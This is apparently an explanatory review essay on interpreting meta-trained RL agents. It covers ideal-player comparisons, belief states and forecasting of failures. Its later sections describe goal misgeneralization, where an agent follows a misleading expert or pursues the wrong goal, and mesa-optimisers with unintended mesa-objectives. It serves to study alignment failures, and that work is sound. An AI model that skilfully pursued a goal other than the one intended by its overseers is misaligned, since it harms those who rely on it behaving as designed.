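The direction of the map matters because a network may have several states that correspond to one state of the ideal player. Suppose the task is to predict the tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and the ideal player counts heads and tails. After either heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads, it has counted two heads and one tail, so it is in the same state and gives heads a 3/5 chance on the next toss. A network could also predict 3/5 both times but end in two different states. For example, one of its memory units might be at 0.2 after the first sequence and at 0.6 after the second.

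The network-to-ideal map can send both 0.2 and 0.6 to "two heads, one tail", but the ideal-to-network map can return only one value for that state. If we consider just these two sequences, which are equally likely, the map with the lowest squared error returns 0.4, which is wrong for both. The network may never be at 0.4 in normal use, so its prediction from there could be far from 3/5. In this case the ideal player simulates the network but not the reverse, even though the network predicts perfectly. The only difference is that the network also remembers the order of the tosses, which is useless for this task.

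### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues trained and tested ten recurrent networks on each of 14 tasks, all 20 steps long. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a normal distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits. The networks had 64 memory values on the prediction tasks and 512 on the bandits, while the ideal player needed two to four.

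The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal player, as the theory of Ortega and colleagues predicts for successful training. On the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues compared average rewards rather than choices, because several policies can be optimal. A small difference in reward shows that the network earned about as much as the ideal player, though it may have pulled different arms.

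To compare the computations, the experimenters reduced each network's state to its top principal components, keeping as many components as there are numbers in the ideal player's state. These components explained 88 to 97 percent of the variance in the trained networks' activity. The maps were small neural networks with three hidden layers, trained on 500 episodes and tested on another 500.

State and output errors were both low on almost all tasks in the network-to-ideal direction, but the output error was often too large to ignore in the ideal-to-network direction. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks kept more information than they needed, as in the coin example, because training doesn't reward merging states that require the same output.

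The procedure may have added to the failure. The ideal-to-network map sets only the top principal components, and Mikulik and colleagues set the rest to their average values. If the network's output depends on one of those smaller components, that output will be wrong even when the map sets the top ones correctly. We therefore can't tell from the output error how much of the problem comes from remembering the order of events.

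Success in the network-to-ideal direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the map recovers the right counts, the ideal player produces the optimal output from them, so comparing that output with the network's repeats the behavioural test. Any network that behaves optimally will pass if the counts can be recovered from its memory, however it stores them. Only the ideal-to-network direction tests whether the network has condensed its history into the same few numbers.

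### Why untrained networks pass part of the test

On the bandits, even untrained networks had low state errors, often not significantly different from those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. In a large recurrent network with random weights, each input changes the activity differently and traces of earlier inputs persist, so different histories almost always leave the network in different states. Twenty coin tosses, for example, have more than a million possible sequences but only 21 possible counts of heads. If every sequence has its own state, a flexible enough map can learn which states belong to which count, and so compute the count itself from the network's record of the tosses.

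An untrained network fails the output test because its random outputs don't match the ideal player's. Researchers who only decode beliefs from a network's memory don't have this safeguard, so they should at least apply the same decoder to an untrained copy and report both results.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a more general version of this warning. They studied causal abstraction, which tests a candidate algorithm by intervening on the network. The researcher uses a map to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable with its value from another input, and translates back. The intervention succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.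 One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activity, which also causes the reservoir effect.

This happens in practice too. Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached a 100 percent success rate on language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map needed may therefore be more informative about a network than the existence of a map that works. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches but misses algorithms whose variables the network stores non-linearly.

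State-machine simulation partly protects against this problem because no map, however powerful, can turn one count into several network states, even though a more powerful map can turn a million network states into 21 counts. A low state error in the ideal-to-network direction is therefore much harder to get by accident, as long as the network's states differ from one another.

### Hidden facts that change

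Kuo and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks where the hidden facts can change, gathering information carries a penalty, or the actions are continuous. In the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger, which gives the agent a reward of -100, and the other hides a treasure, which gives 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, with a penalty of 1 each time. What it hears is correct 80 percent of the time in an easy version and 70 percent in a hard one. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the chance that it hides the treasure exceeds 100/110, or about 91 percent. Starting from even odds, the agent needs to hear at least two matching sounds to reach that level in the easy version and three in the hard one.

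If the tiger stays put, the order of the sounds doesn't matter, and the ideal player reaches the same belief after left-right-left as after right-left-left. In another version, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step, so recent sounds count for more. With 70 percent accuracy, the chance that the tiger is on the left is about 67 percent after left-right-left and 73 percent after right-left-left. A network therefore needs separate states for these two histories only if the tiger moves. A researcher has to work out the ideal belief for a task to tell whether a network remembers more than it needs.

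The standard and predictive agents both had 256 recurrent units, followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units that carried everything the policy could use. The standard agent learned from reward alone. In the predictive agent, reward trained only the policy, while the recurrent units and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward. A regularisation term also penalised changes to the bottleneck's summary that were larger than the new evidence required.

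The table gives state errors in the ideal-to-network direction, in hundredths, averaged over at least five training runs. The "hidden-goal cart" is a vehicle on a track that has to find out from noisy rewards which end is the goal.

| Task | Standard agent's return | Standard, bottleneck | Predictive, bottleneck | Predictive, recurrent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Near optimal | 5.4 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
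| Bandit with changing arms | Near optimal | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Fixed tiger, 80 percent accuracy | Near optimal | 8.0 | 2.9 | 28.3 |
| Moving tiger, 70 percent accuracy | Below optimal | 7.1 | 2.3 | 20.7 |
| Informative-arm bandit | Below optimal | 51.3 | 2.3 | 39.3 |
| Hidden-goal cart | Near optimal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 32.8 |

As on the two-armed bandit, the standard agent earned a near-optimal return on several other tasks without a compact belief state. In the Tiger tasks, its bottleneck contained the belief along with other information, and the network-to-ideal map recovered the belief with an error of less than 0.1 hundredths. Both agents had bottlenecks of the same size, so the narrow layer alone doesn't explain the predictive agent's lower errors. Even in the predictive agent, the match was good only at the bottleneck. On the two-armed bandit, its recurrent units were further from the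 ideal belief than the standard agent's, at 21.4 compared with 11.4. Whether an agent has a belief state can therefore depend on which layer is examined.

The squared error also depends on how widely the network's activity varies, so a network whose activity covers a smaller range will have smaller errors for that reason alone. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the components to equal variance before fitting their maps, but Kuo and colleagues don't describe such a step.

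One of their ablations shows that a low state error can be misleading. When they removed the regularisation term on the informative-arm bandit, the state error in the ideal-to-network direction barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.6. But the output error in the same direction rose from 3.3 to 59.3, and the state error in the network-to-ideal direction rose from 0.1 to 24.4. The bottleneck's activity probably no longer varied much with the agent's belief, which would make it easy to predict but useless to a policy. A researcher therefore needs low errors on both measures in both directions before calling two machines equivalent.

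In a second ablation, Kuo and colleagues trained the recurrent units on reward as well as prediction. This didn't consistently bring the bottleneck closer to the ideal belief, so they attribute the improvement mainly to learning to predict.

They also tested whether the better representations help on altered tasks. They trained agents with a moving tiger and 70 percent accuracy, then tested them at 80 percent without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94 and the standard agent's was −25.56. However, the standard agent was already below the optimum on its training task, so part of the gap may come from a worse policy rather than worse transfer. A fairer comparison would start from a task where both agents earn the same return. In another test, the agents trained on informative-arm bandits whose target was always among the first five arms, then continued training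 with the target among the other five. The predictive agent learned the new targets significantly faster.

### An agent that bought a clue and wasted it

On the informative-arm bandit, Kuo and colleagues' standard agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently go on to choose the target. This failure needs explaining because an agent that Wang and colleagues trained on reward alone solved almost the same task. Kuo and colleagues' version lasts six pulls instead of five.

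Such a half-learned strategy can still be worthwhile, because the skill needed to break even is as low here as in the five-pull version. Training on reward can therefore favour getting the clue long before the agent has learned to read it. To beat an orderly search of the ordinary arms, however, the agent has to pick the target on about 44 percent of its five remaining pulls.

Reading it was harder for Kuo and colleagues' agent. Instead of Wang and colleagues' one-hot code, it received the last reward as a single number, and it had to turn ten values only 0.1 apart into ten different actions. Suppose a single linear layer had to do this. It could give arm $a$ the score

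$$k\,(2c_a r - c_a^2)$$

where $r$ is the last reward, $c_a$ is the clue that points to arm $a$, and $k$ sets the size of the weights. The right arm then has the highest score, but it beats its neighbour by only $0.01k$. To make the right arm about 150 times as likely as its neighbour, the scores must differ by 5, so $k$ has to be 500 and the largest weight 1,000. With a one-hot code, a weight of 5 from each clue to its arm is enough. A real network can spread this amplification over several layers, but it starts with small weights and has to learn all of it.

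The predictive agent received the same single number and solved the task, so the encoding doesn't make the task impossible, but it probably makes the task hard to learn from reward alone. If the clue points to arm 3 and the agent pulls arm 7, the low reward discourages pulling arm 7 without indicating which arm was better. An agent that must also predict the reward from each pull gets a more direct training signal, because its prediction errors disappear only once its memory separates the ten clues.

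The two experiments differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues used a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information, gave it the number of the current pull as input, and had no bottleneck. They also phased out the term that favours random actions, while Kuo and colleagues gave it a constant weight of 0.3 to 0.5. That constant term could have slowed learning or stopped it early, but it can't explain the failure if training reached its optimum. Even at 0.5, the best policy after the clue would choose the target more than 99 percent of the time, because the target's reward is 4 higher than any other arm's. The encoding is the most plausible cause, but confirming this would require training both agents with both encodings and changing nothing else.

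### When nobody has a candidate

Mikulik and colleagues point out that simulation can compare any two agents, so the reference machine doesn't have to be optimal. But the researcher still needs a machine simple enough to understand. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) describes a method, developed mainly for animals and people, for getting one from behaviour alone.

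In one study, researchers trained small recurrent networks, some with only one to four units, to predict a subject's next choice from its earlier actions, observations and rewards. The goal was to match the subject's choices, including the mistakes, rather than to earn reward. To find out how much the subject had to remember, the researchers added units until predictions on held-out trials stopped improving. One or two units were enough for most animals on two-choice tasks, and up to four when the effects of the actions could also reverse. Networks needed 5 to 20 units to predict people's choices on more complex tasks.

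Across eight datasets, the tiny networks predicted choices better than hand-written models that tracked the same number of variables. To check the method, Ji-An and colleagues fitted the networks to simulated learners whose rules they knew. The best network predicted the learners' choices as well as the true rule did, and it had as many units as that rule had variables.

A network with one unit is small enough to draw. Let the preference at trial $t$ be

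$$L(t) = \log \frac{P(\text{action 1})}{P(\text{action 2})}$$

so that zero means indifference and a positive number favours action 1. For each possible result of a trial, the researcher plots the change $L(t+1) - L(t)$ against $L(t)$. This plot, a phase portrait, shows the whole learning rule. Where a curve crosses zero, that result leaves the preference unchanged. For a learner with a constant learning rate $\alpha$, each curve is a straight line, $\alpha(L^* - L)$, where $L^*$ is the preference that the learner approaches if the same result keeps occurring. A bent curve means that the learning rate depends on the current preference.

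Networks with two units need a two-dimensional plot with arrows. Ji-An and colleagues used such plots to find a rule that no one had proposed for the task. After an unrewarded choice, a monkey's value for the chosen action drifted towards its value for the other action, not towards zero. When they added this rule to an ordinary learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network did.

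For animals and people, the main obstacle is getting enough data. The tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed the hand-written models. For one mouse, 350 trials were enough when a larger network first learned from many animals and the tiny one then learned to match the larger network's choice probabilities. Meta-trained agents avoid this problem because they can play as many episodes as the researcher wants, and they give the exact probability of every action, which contains far more information than a single choice.

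Another limit is that the number of units only estimates how much the subject remembers. The estimate can be too low if some variable changes very slowly, and too high if a small network needs extra units to produce curves of the right shape. Ji-An and colleagues also expect the method to be difficult to scale to more complex tasks. A researcher could test whether the agent's own memory works in the same way as the tiny network by using the tiny network as the reference machine in a state-machine simulation.

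### Reading a meta-trained agent's preferences

Ji-An and colleagues applied the same plots to meta-trained agents on the two-step task. They read the preference directly from the agent's action probabilities, so they didn't need to fit a tiny network. They trained agents with 48 memory units from five random seeds. The better action led to the good state 80 percent of the time, and that state gave a reward 80 percent of the time. Which state was good could change during an episode. The agents earned 0.64 per trial on average, compared with 0.5 for random choices and 0.68 for an agent that always knew the right action.

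Two kinds of candidate predict different curves. A Bayesian learner tracks the probability that state A is the good one. The model-based learners in the comparison track the value of each state and update it at a constant rate. Suppose each kind of learner favours A and then gets an unexpected reward in B:

| Learner | Moderate preference for A | Strong preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, probability that A is good | 0.80 falls to 0.50 | 0.95 falls to 0.83 |
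| Constant learning rate of 0.3, value of A | 0.60 falls to 0.12 | 0.90 falls to 0.33 |

The Bayesian figures leave out the small chance that the good state has just changed. In this example, the Bayesian learner updates less the more strongly it favours A, while the constant-rate learner updates more. The trained agents' curves resembled the Bayesian learner's and differed from those of the model-based learners and of animals on the same task. Before training had converged, the agents' curves didn't resemble those of any known model.

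This is better evidence than the stay probabilities Wang and colleagues used, because it shows how the agent responds at every level of preference rather than only on average. It shows that the agent updates something like a belief about the hidden state. It doesn't show whether the agent looks ahead from that belief, because a planner and a fixed rule with the same belief choose the same action on this task.

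The match was also not exact. For a one-variable Bayesian learner, the current preference and the latest result determine the next preference, so each result gives a single curve. The trained agents' plots showed several roughly parallel curves for the same result, because the same reward could change the same preference by different amounts depending on the agent's history. Ji-An and colleagues call this a history effect and attribute it to the way the network represents past inputs. The coin-tossing network also had extra memory, ending in two states where the ideal counter has one, but here the extra memory alters later choices. The effect on reward must be small, since the agents earned close to the maximum, so comparing returns would probably not have revealed the history effect.

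## Predict what the agent will do on unfamiliar tasks

When a candidate algorithm matches a trained agent, a researcher can run the algorithm on tasks that are new to the agent to predict what the agent will do. Predicting failures is especially useful, because a strategy that earns the highest possible return in training can do badly elsewhere while the agent looks as competent as before. Comparing the prediction with the agent's actual behavior also tests the algorithm again. If they differ, the algorithm was wrong or described only the part of the strategy that the agent used on the training tasks.

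### Bandit agents on one another's tasks

Wang and colleagues trained two-armed bandit agents on five task distributions and tested them on all five:

| Distribution | Payout probabilities of the two arms |
|---|---|
| Independent | Each anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Linked, uniform | Any pair that adds up to 1 |
| Linked, easy | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Linked, medium | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Linked, hard | 0.6 and 0.4 |

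Agents trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins strategy when tested on linked arms, and better than agents trained on independent arms. Training on linked arms hurt performance on independent arms.

A Bayesian account of the agents predicts both results, and also that the two mismatches differ in kind. An agent trained on independent arms treats every pair of probabilities as possible, including pairs that add up to one. It wastes pulls by learning about each arm separately, but enough evidence will lead it to the better arm. An agent trained on linked arms gives a pair such as 0.6 and 0.9 a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

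For the four linked distributions, the account makes the stronger prediction that an agent that had fully learned any one of them would play optimally on the other three. The best policy on all four is to keep a running tally of the evidence for left against right and pull the arm it favors. Both arms are equally informative, so the agent never has a reason to pull the one that looks worse. The gap between the arms affects how confident the agent should be, but not which arm it should pull.

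Agents trained on the easy or medium tasks fit this prediction. They did well on the uniform linked tasks and matched or slightly beat the hard-trained agents on the hard tasks. But agents trained on the hard tasks did relatively poorly on the other linked tasks, so they can't have learned the tally exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may explain this. A wrong pull loses only 0.2 in expected reward on a hard task, compared with 0.8 on an easy one, so the training signal is much weaker. The failed prediction revealed incomplete training that a researcher looking only at scores on the hard tasks could easily have missed.

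### A calculation: how often the tally settles on the worse arm

We can calculate exactly how the tally behaves on independent arms. The example here is a calculation for an ideal learner, not an experimental result. The learner assumes it is facing a medium task, so it believes that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The actual probabilities are 0.6 for the left arm and 0.9 for the right.

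A win on the left arm multiplies the odds that left is the good arm by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a loss divides them by 3. Wins and losses on the right arm have the opposite effect. If $n$ is the number of results in favour of left minus the number in favour of right, the odds are $3^n$. The learner pulls left when $n$ is positive or zero and right when $n$ is negative.

While the learner pulls left, $n$ rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. Let $u$ be the probability that $n$ ever drops one step below its current value, when it rises with probability $p$. It either drops at once, or rises and then has to drop twice:

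$$u = (1-p) + p\,u^2$$

For $p$ above one half, the solution that applies is $u = (1-p)/p$. With $p = 0.6$, the learner ever switches from a tie to the right arm with probability 2/3, and stays with the left arm for good with probability 1/3. Once it has switched, each win on the right arm moves $n$ further away from the tie. Wins now come with probability 0.9, so the learner ever returns to the tie with probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Let $w$ be the probability that a learner at the tie eventually settles on the left arm. Then

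$$w = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{9}\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{1/3}{25/27} = \frac{9}{25}$$

The learner therefore settles permanently on the worse arm in 36 percent of long episodes and loses 0.3 per pull, even though it is optimal on its training tasks. It also becomes virtually certain that it chose the better arm. After 60 wins and 40 losses on the left arm, it puts the odds in favour of left at $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, because the only alternative in its model is that left pays 25 percent of the time.

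The tie rule doesn't affect the return in training, but it has a large effect here. The learner would settle on the worse arm in only 4 percent of episodes if it broke ties in favor of the right arm, and in about 17 percent if it broke them at random. Training can leave such details to chance, so a researcher should measure what the agent does at a tie before forecasting a failure rate.

The same reasoning gives a forecast for every pair of arms:

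| True payout probabilities | Long-run behaviour of the tally |
|---|---|
| One above 1/2, one below | Settles on the better arm |
| Both above 1/2 | Settles on one arm, sometimes the worse |
| Both below 1/2 | Keeps switching and never settles |

With arms that pay 20 and 10 percent of the time, the learner pulls the better one in 4/7 of trials, only slightly more than chance. If the probabilities are independent and uniform, half of all tasks fall in the first row, where the tally eventually does well, so an average score over independent tasks doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Wang and colleagues reported total regret, which shows that performance dropped but not whether it dropped on these tasks. A researcher could test the candidate more sharply by repeatedly running an agent trained on medium tasks on arms that pay 60 and 90 percent of the time, and counting how often it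 gets stuck.

### Agents that learned to follow an expert

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, studied a much richer strategy. Their agent moves through a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order, and both the order and the spheres' positions change every episode. The first sphere it enters always gives a reward of 1. After that, a correct sphere gives 1 and an incorrect one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the incorrect sphere had been its first. The reverse order also counts as correct, so a random guess at the whole order is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$ for $n$ spheres, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five.

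During training, a bot scripted to visit the spheres in the correct order was often present, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent got no reward for staying near the bot but learned to follow it from sphere to sphere, remember the route, and continue alone after the bot had gone.

No reward or loss term specified this copying, but two other parts of the setup favoured it. An extra loss trained the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. The training schedule also depended directly on a measure of copying, which the team calls cultural transmission:

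$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout the episode, for the first half, or never. An agent that follows the expert perfectly has a CT of 0.75 if it remembers nothing and 1 if it remembers perfectly. CT is 0 for an agent that doesn't need the expert and for one that never scores. The schedule widened the range of tasks when CT was high and narrowed it when CT was low.

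Agents that behave differently can get the same CT score. An agent that earns three quarters of the expert's score both with the expert and after it leaves gets 0.75, and so does a perfect follower with no memory. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges this, so the team tested following and recall separately.

To find out which parts of the setup were necessary, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them one at a time, with ten training runs for each version:

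| Removed from training | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | No score, because the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
| The agent's memory | No score |
| The loss for predicting the bot's position | No score, because the agent treated the bot as background noise |
| The bot's disappearances | The agent followed but could not continue alone |
| The adaptive schedule | Much lower scores and less copying in complex worlds |

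The first row resembles the failures that Norman and Clune found. Without a guide, an unskilled agent mostly enters wrong spheres, so training discourages visits before the agent can learn from them.

In a small, empty world with four spheres and no adaptive schedule, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot, and then to remember. In the last phase, its score kept rising while CT fell back towards 0. It had learned to try out sphere orders by itself and then completed the cycle more efficiently than the bot. A forecast therefore depends on when training stopped, because the agent relies on the bot in the third phase but not in the fourth.

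The adaptive schedule removed this last phase. In the earlier version of the paper, the team reports that gradually enlarging the world kept CT above 0.7, and the agent never became independent. The expert stayed useful for longer in harder worlds. So the schedule that produced the most capable copier also kept it from learning to check an order for itself.

### Evidence that it copies

Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from animal research in which half the subjects see one solution to a problem and half see another. The spheres suit this test because both directions around the cycle earn the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown. This is strong evidence that the demonstration determined the agent's route, since an agent that worked out the order alone would have no reason to prefer that direction.

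The agent trained on episodes of 1,800 steps, but in tests it also kept scoring from memory for several periods of 900 steps after the bot had left. It could copy recorded human play too, although all the recordings came from one member of the team. When the experimenters added random movements to the bot, the agent could still recall the route with up to 30 percent noise and follow the bot with up to 50 percent, even though it had never trained with a noisy expert.

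It is less clear whether the agent remembered a path through the world or the order of the spheres. To find out, the team proposes moving the spheres when the bot disappears. An agent that remembers the path should go to the old positions, while one that remembers the order should go to the new ones.

The team trained a classifier to detect the bot from the network's memory, and found that the activity of the memory unit with the most weight showed whether the bot was present. A classifier's ability to detect the bot varied sharply with how the agent was trained, which the team attributes at least partly to the position-predicting loss. The unit is therefore weak evidence of a representation that emerged from reward alone. The reported interventions on such units measured the classifier's accuracy, so they don't show how the units affect the agent's movements.

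Another unit became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere gave a positive reward. The agent therefore could not have used this unit to detect that it was on the wrong route, though other units may have tracked reward.

### A misleading demonstrator

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to an incorrect sphere next. They used worlds with obstacles and five spheres, kept the bot visible throughout, and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy, even though it observed every negative reward.

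The first sphere gives 1 and each later one gives −1, so an agent that follows the anti-expert into $k$ spheres ends with $2-k$, or −10 after 12 spheres. An incorrect sphere counts as a new start, so two of the other four spheres are correct next steps. If the agent had left the anti-expert and picked one of those four at random, its expected reward for the next sphere would have been 0 instead of a certain −1. Standing still would also have avoided the loss.

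Bhoopchand and colleagues found the same weakness. In one example, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept walking the wrong route alone. The earlier version of the paper describes a more informative episode, in which the bot was correct for 900 steps and then incorrect. By then the agent had been rewarded on the correct route and could have remembered it, but it followed the bot onto the wrong one. This suggests that the agent follows the bot when one is visible and otherwise uses its memory, though a single episode is only an illustration.

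The failure has the same source as the one in the bandit calculation. The experts in training were nearly perfect, so a Bayesian learner trained with them would give almost no weight to the chance that an expert was misleading. If it received a negative reward while following the bot, the most likely explanation would be its own mistake, such as brushing against the wrong sphere, and the best response would be to get back behind the bot. Nobody has shown that the agent reasons this way, but it had little reason during training to leave the bot after a penalty.

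Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills on a new task but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They contrast it with a loss of capability, which they produced by turning the agent's view upside down, so that it got stuck and did nothing coherent. The difference matters for forecasting because greater skill usually repairs a loss of capability but can make a misdirected agent's behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about planners, which pursue a wrong goal more effectively when they predict the world better. A clumsier follower would likewise have reached fewer wrong spheres.

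Their definition requires only that the agent could quickly be tuned to do the intended task in the new setting, and that its actual behaviour there fits some other task well. The agent doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

### What testing beforehand would have revealed

Before any test with a misleading bot, a researcher could have written down two candidate strategies, which are to follow any visible bot or to follow a bot only while doing so brings reward. Both earn the same reward when the bots are reliable experts, so the training score and tests on new worlds can't distinguish them. The two-direction test can't either, because both demonstrations were correct. Adding noise to the bot's movements doesn't help, because the bot becomes less efficient but still leads towards the correct spheres.

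A bot that visits the wrong spheres separates the two candidates within a few visits, because both would follow it at first but only the second would leave after a penalty or two. A researcher could also have used the reward control, withholding or reversing the agent's reward input while a correct bot was present. If the agent followed the bot just as closely, its following did not depend on reward, and the researcher could have forecast that penalties would not stop it.

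To find such tests systematically, one can list what stayed constant in training and vary each item. Episode length is easy to overlook. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where apples gave reward, monsters took it away, and shields destroyed monsters on contact. In the 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

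The agent trained on 25 steps did not ignore apples completely, so its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". A forecast based on either rule alone would have been wrong about how strongly the agent preferred shields. The agent could see the whole grid, so this experiment tests generalisation rather than adaptation from memory.

In another example, an agent trains on a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Shah and colleagues repeated earlier work showing that the agent learns to run to the end and mostly ignores a coin placed elsewhere. They also found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward in those altered levels, so the agent had evidently been hitting coins by accident on its way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same game to show that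 an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right.

Placing the training coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins throughout the level. Shah and colleagues describe this as mild diversity, but only the distance the coins moved was mild. Coins appeared at steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so about two thirds of them were no longer at the end, and an agent that ran past them would often have lost the reward.

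Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the follower with noisy experts and with experts that pursue other objectives, so that it learns whom to copy. How often such experts appear also matters. Suppose blind following loses 20 points in an episode with a misleading expert. If one expert in a thousand is misleading, the average loss is 0.02 points per episode, which may be too small for training to correct. If one in five is misleading, the average loss is 4 points. Designers also have to know what to vary, and Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before an agent is deployed.

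### Whether an adapting agent is an optimiser

Some predictions depend on how the agent chooses its actions. If it follows stored rules, it should fail where those rules don't apply. If it compares possible actions by their predicted results, it may find new ways to reach its goal, even if that goal is one its designers did not intend.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can produce good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but the person who invented it did the searching for a good design. A trained network that runs such a search itself is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective.

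They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from the system's actions. The misled follower has a behavioural objective, roughly to go where the bot goes. This doesn't show that it has a mesa-objective, because every system has some behavioural objective, even if only to behave as it does.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates how the training objective and the mesa-objective can differ with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If it learned to seek red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A fixed rule that steers towards red would also go there, so we can tell from this test what the agent pursues but not whether it searches.

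Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as tasks become more varied. In their simplified model, training has a total effort $P$ to spend, and there are $N$ kinds of task that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ units of search takes $f(x)$ of this effort, and the rest goes into tuning its responses to each kind of task. Training then favours the $x$ that maximises

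$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Search is worthwhile when $x$ exceeds $f(x)/N$. If 10 units of search take 500 units of training effort, search is worthwhile only with more than 50 kinds of task. The informative-arm bandit has ten, one for each clue, so under these invented numbers a stored table would be better. The model assumes that different tasks have nothing in common, which is rarely true. It also leaves out whether gradual training can reach a working search procedure, a question Hubinger and colleagues raise separately. That could be difficult because a partly formed procedure may bring no benefit.

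### The argument that most agents qualify

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by an AI safety company, argues that the conditions for meta-RL are the ordinary conditions of reinforcement learning. It lists four:

1. The agent's observations carry information about reward.
2. They also carry information about its past actions.
3. Its memory persists over time.
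4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

Conjecture argues that the last condition holds even for a single maze if the agent starts from random positions, because it then needs a policy that works from every starting position. Even an agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its surroundings. On this view, most trained agents contain a second learning algorithm, which Conjecture counts as learned optimisation.

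The four conditions make adaptation possible but don't guarantee it, as Lange and Sprekeler's networks showed. A random starting position doesn't create a need to adapt if the agent can see its position.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires search, which is much more than adaptation. The bandit tally adapts after every pull, but it only adds or subtracts one, and its choice depends only on the sign. The difference between learning and search also came up throughout the 2020 dispute over spontaneous emergence. Conjecture accepts that planning is a further step and calls the behavioural evidence for it pretty weak.

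For its theoretical case, Conjecture relies on a formula from Ortega and colleagues. With $\psi$ for the hidden facts of the task and $h$ for the history, it gives the probability of choosing action $a$ as

$$P(a \mid h) = \int P(a \mid \psi, h)\,P(\psi \mid h)\,d\psi$$

Conjecture suggests that an agent might approximate this by sampling a few possible worlds, finding the best action in each and weighing the results, which would resemble planning. However, drawing an action from this formula is Thompson sampling, which training on expert actions favours but training on reward does not. The Bayes-optimal calculation does look ahead, so the broader argument for planning could still hold with a different formula. But Conjecture also accepts that agents might learn heuristics that approximate the result without planning.

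### Searching and steering

In *Selection vs Control*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two things people call optimisation. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. A control process gets only one path through the world, and every step affects the result. A thermostat is a controller that selects nothing. A guided missile may predict its target's movement and still steer by a formula. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside, because it plays each game once but examines many possible moves before making one.

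A bandit is a control problem in these terms, since the agent keeps the reward from every pull, including those it makes to gather information. Trying several arms is therefore not search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which would require the agent to compare the arms internally before pulling one. Demski thinks that a controller with no internal search could still be badly misaligned, although it would not explicitly plan a deception. The follower's large losses fit this description, because steering towards a visible bot and replaying a remembered route would be enough to produce them.

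Demski admits to remaining somewhat confused about the distinction, partly because one can analyse the same system in both ways. It is easier to apply if one asks what would happen under particular interventions:

| Claim | Test | Result if the claim is true | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adapts | Reset its memory during a task | It has to learn the hidden facts again | Its behaviour continues unchanged |
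| It searches over options | Find its internal prediction for an option it is about to reject, and make that prediction better | It switches to that option | Its choice stays the same or becomes erratic |
| It holds a goal of its own | Change the internal value of one outcome, then test it in new surroundings | It finds suitable new routes to the newly valued outcome | Only some familiar responses change |

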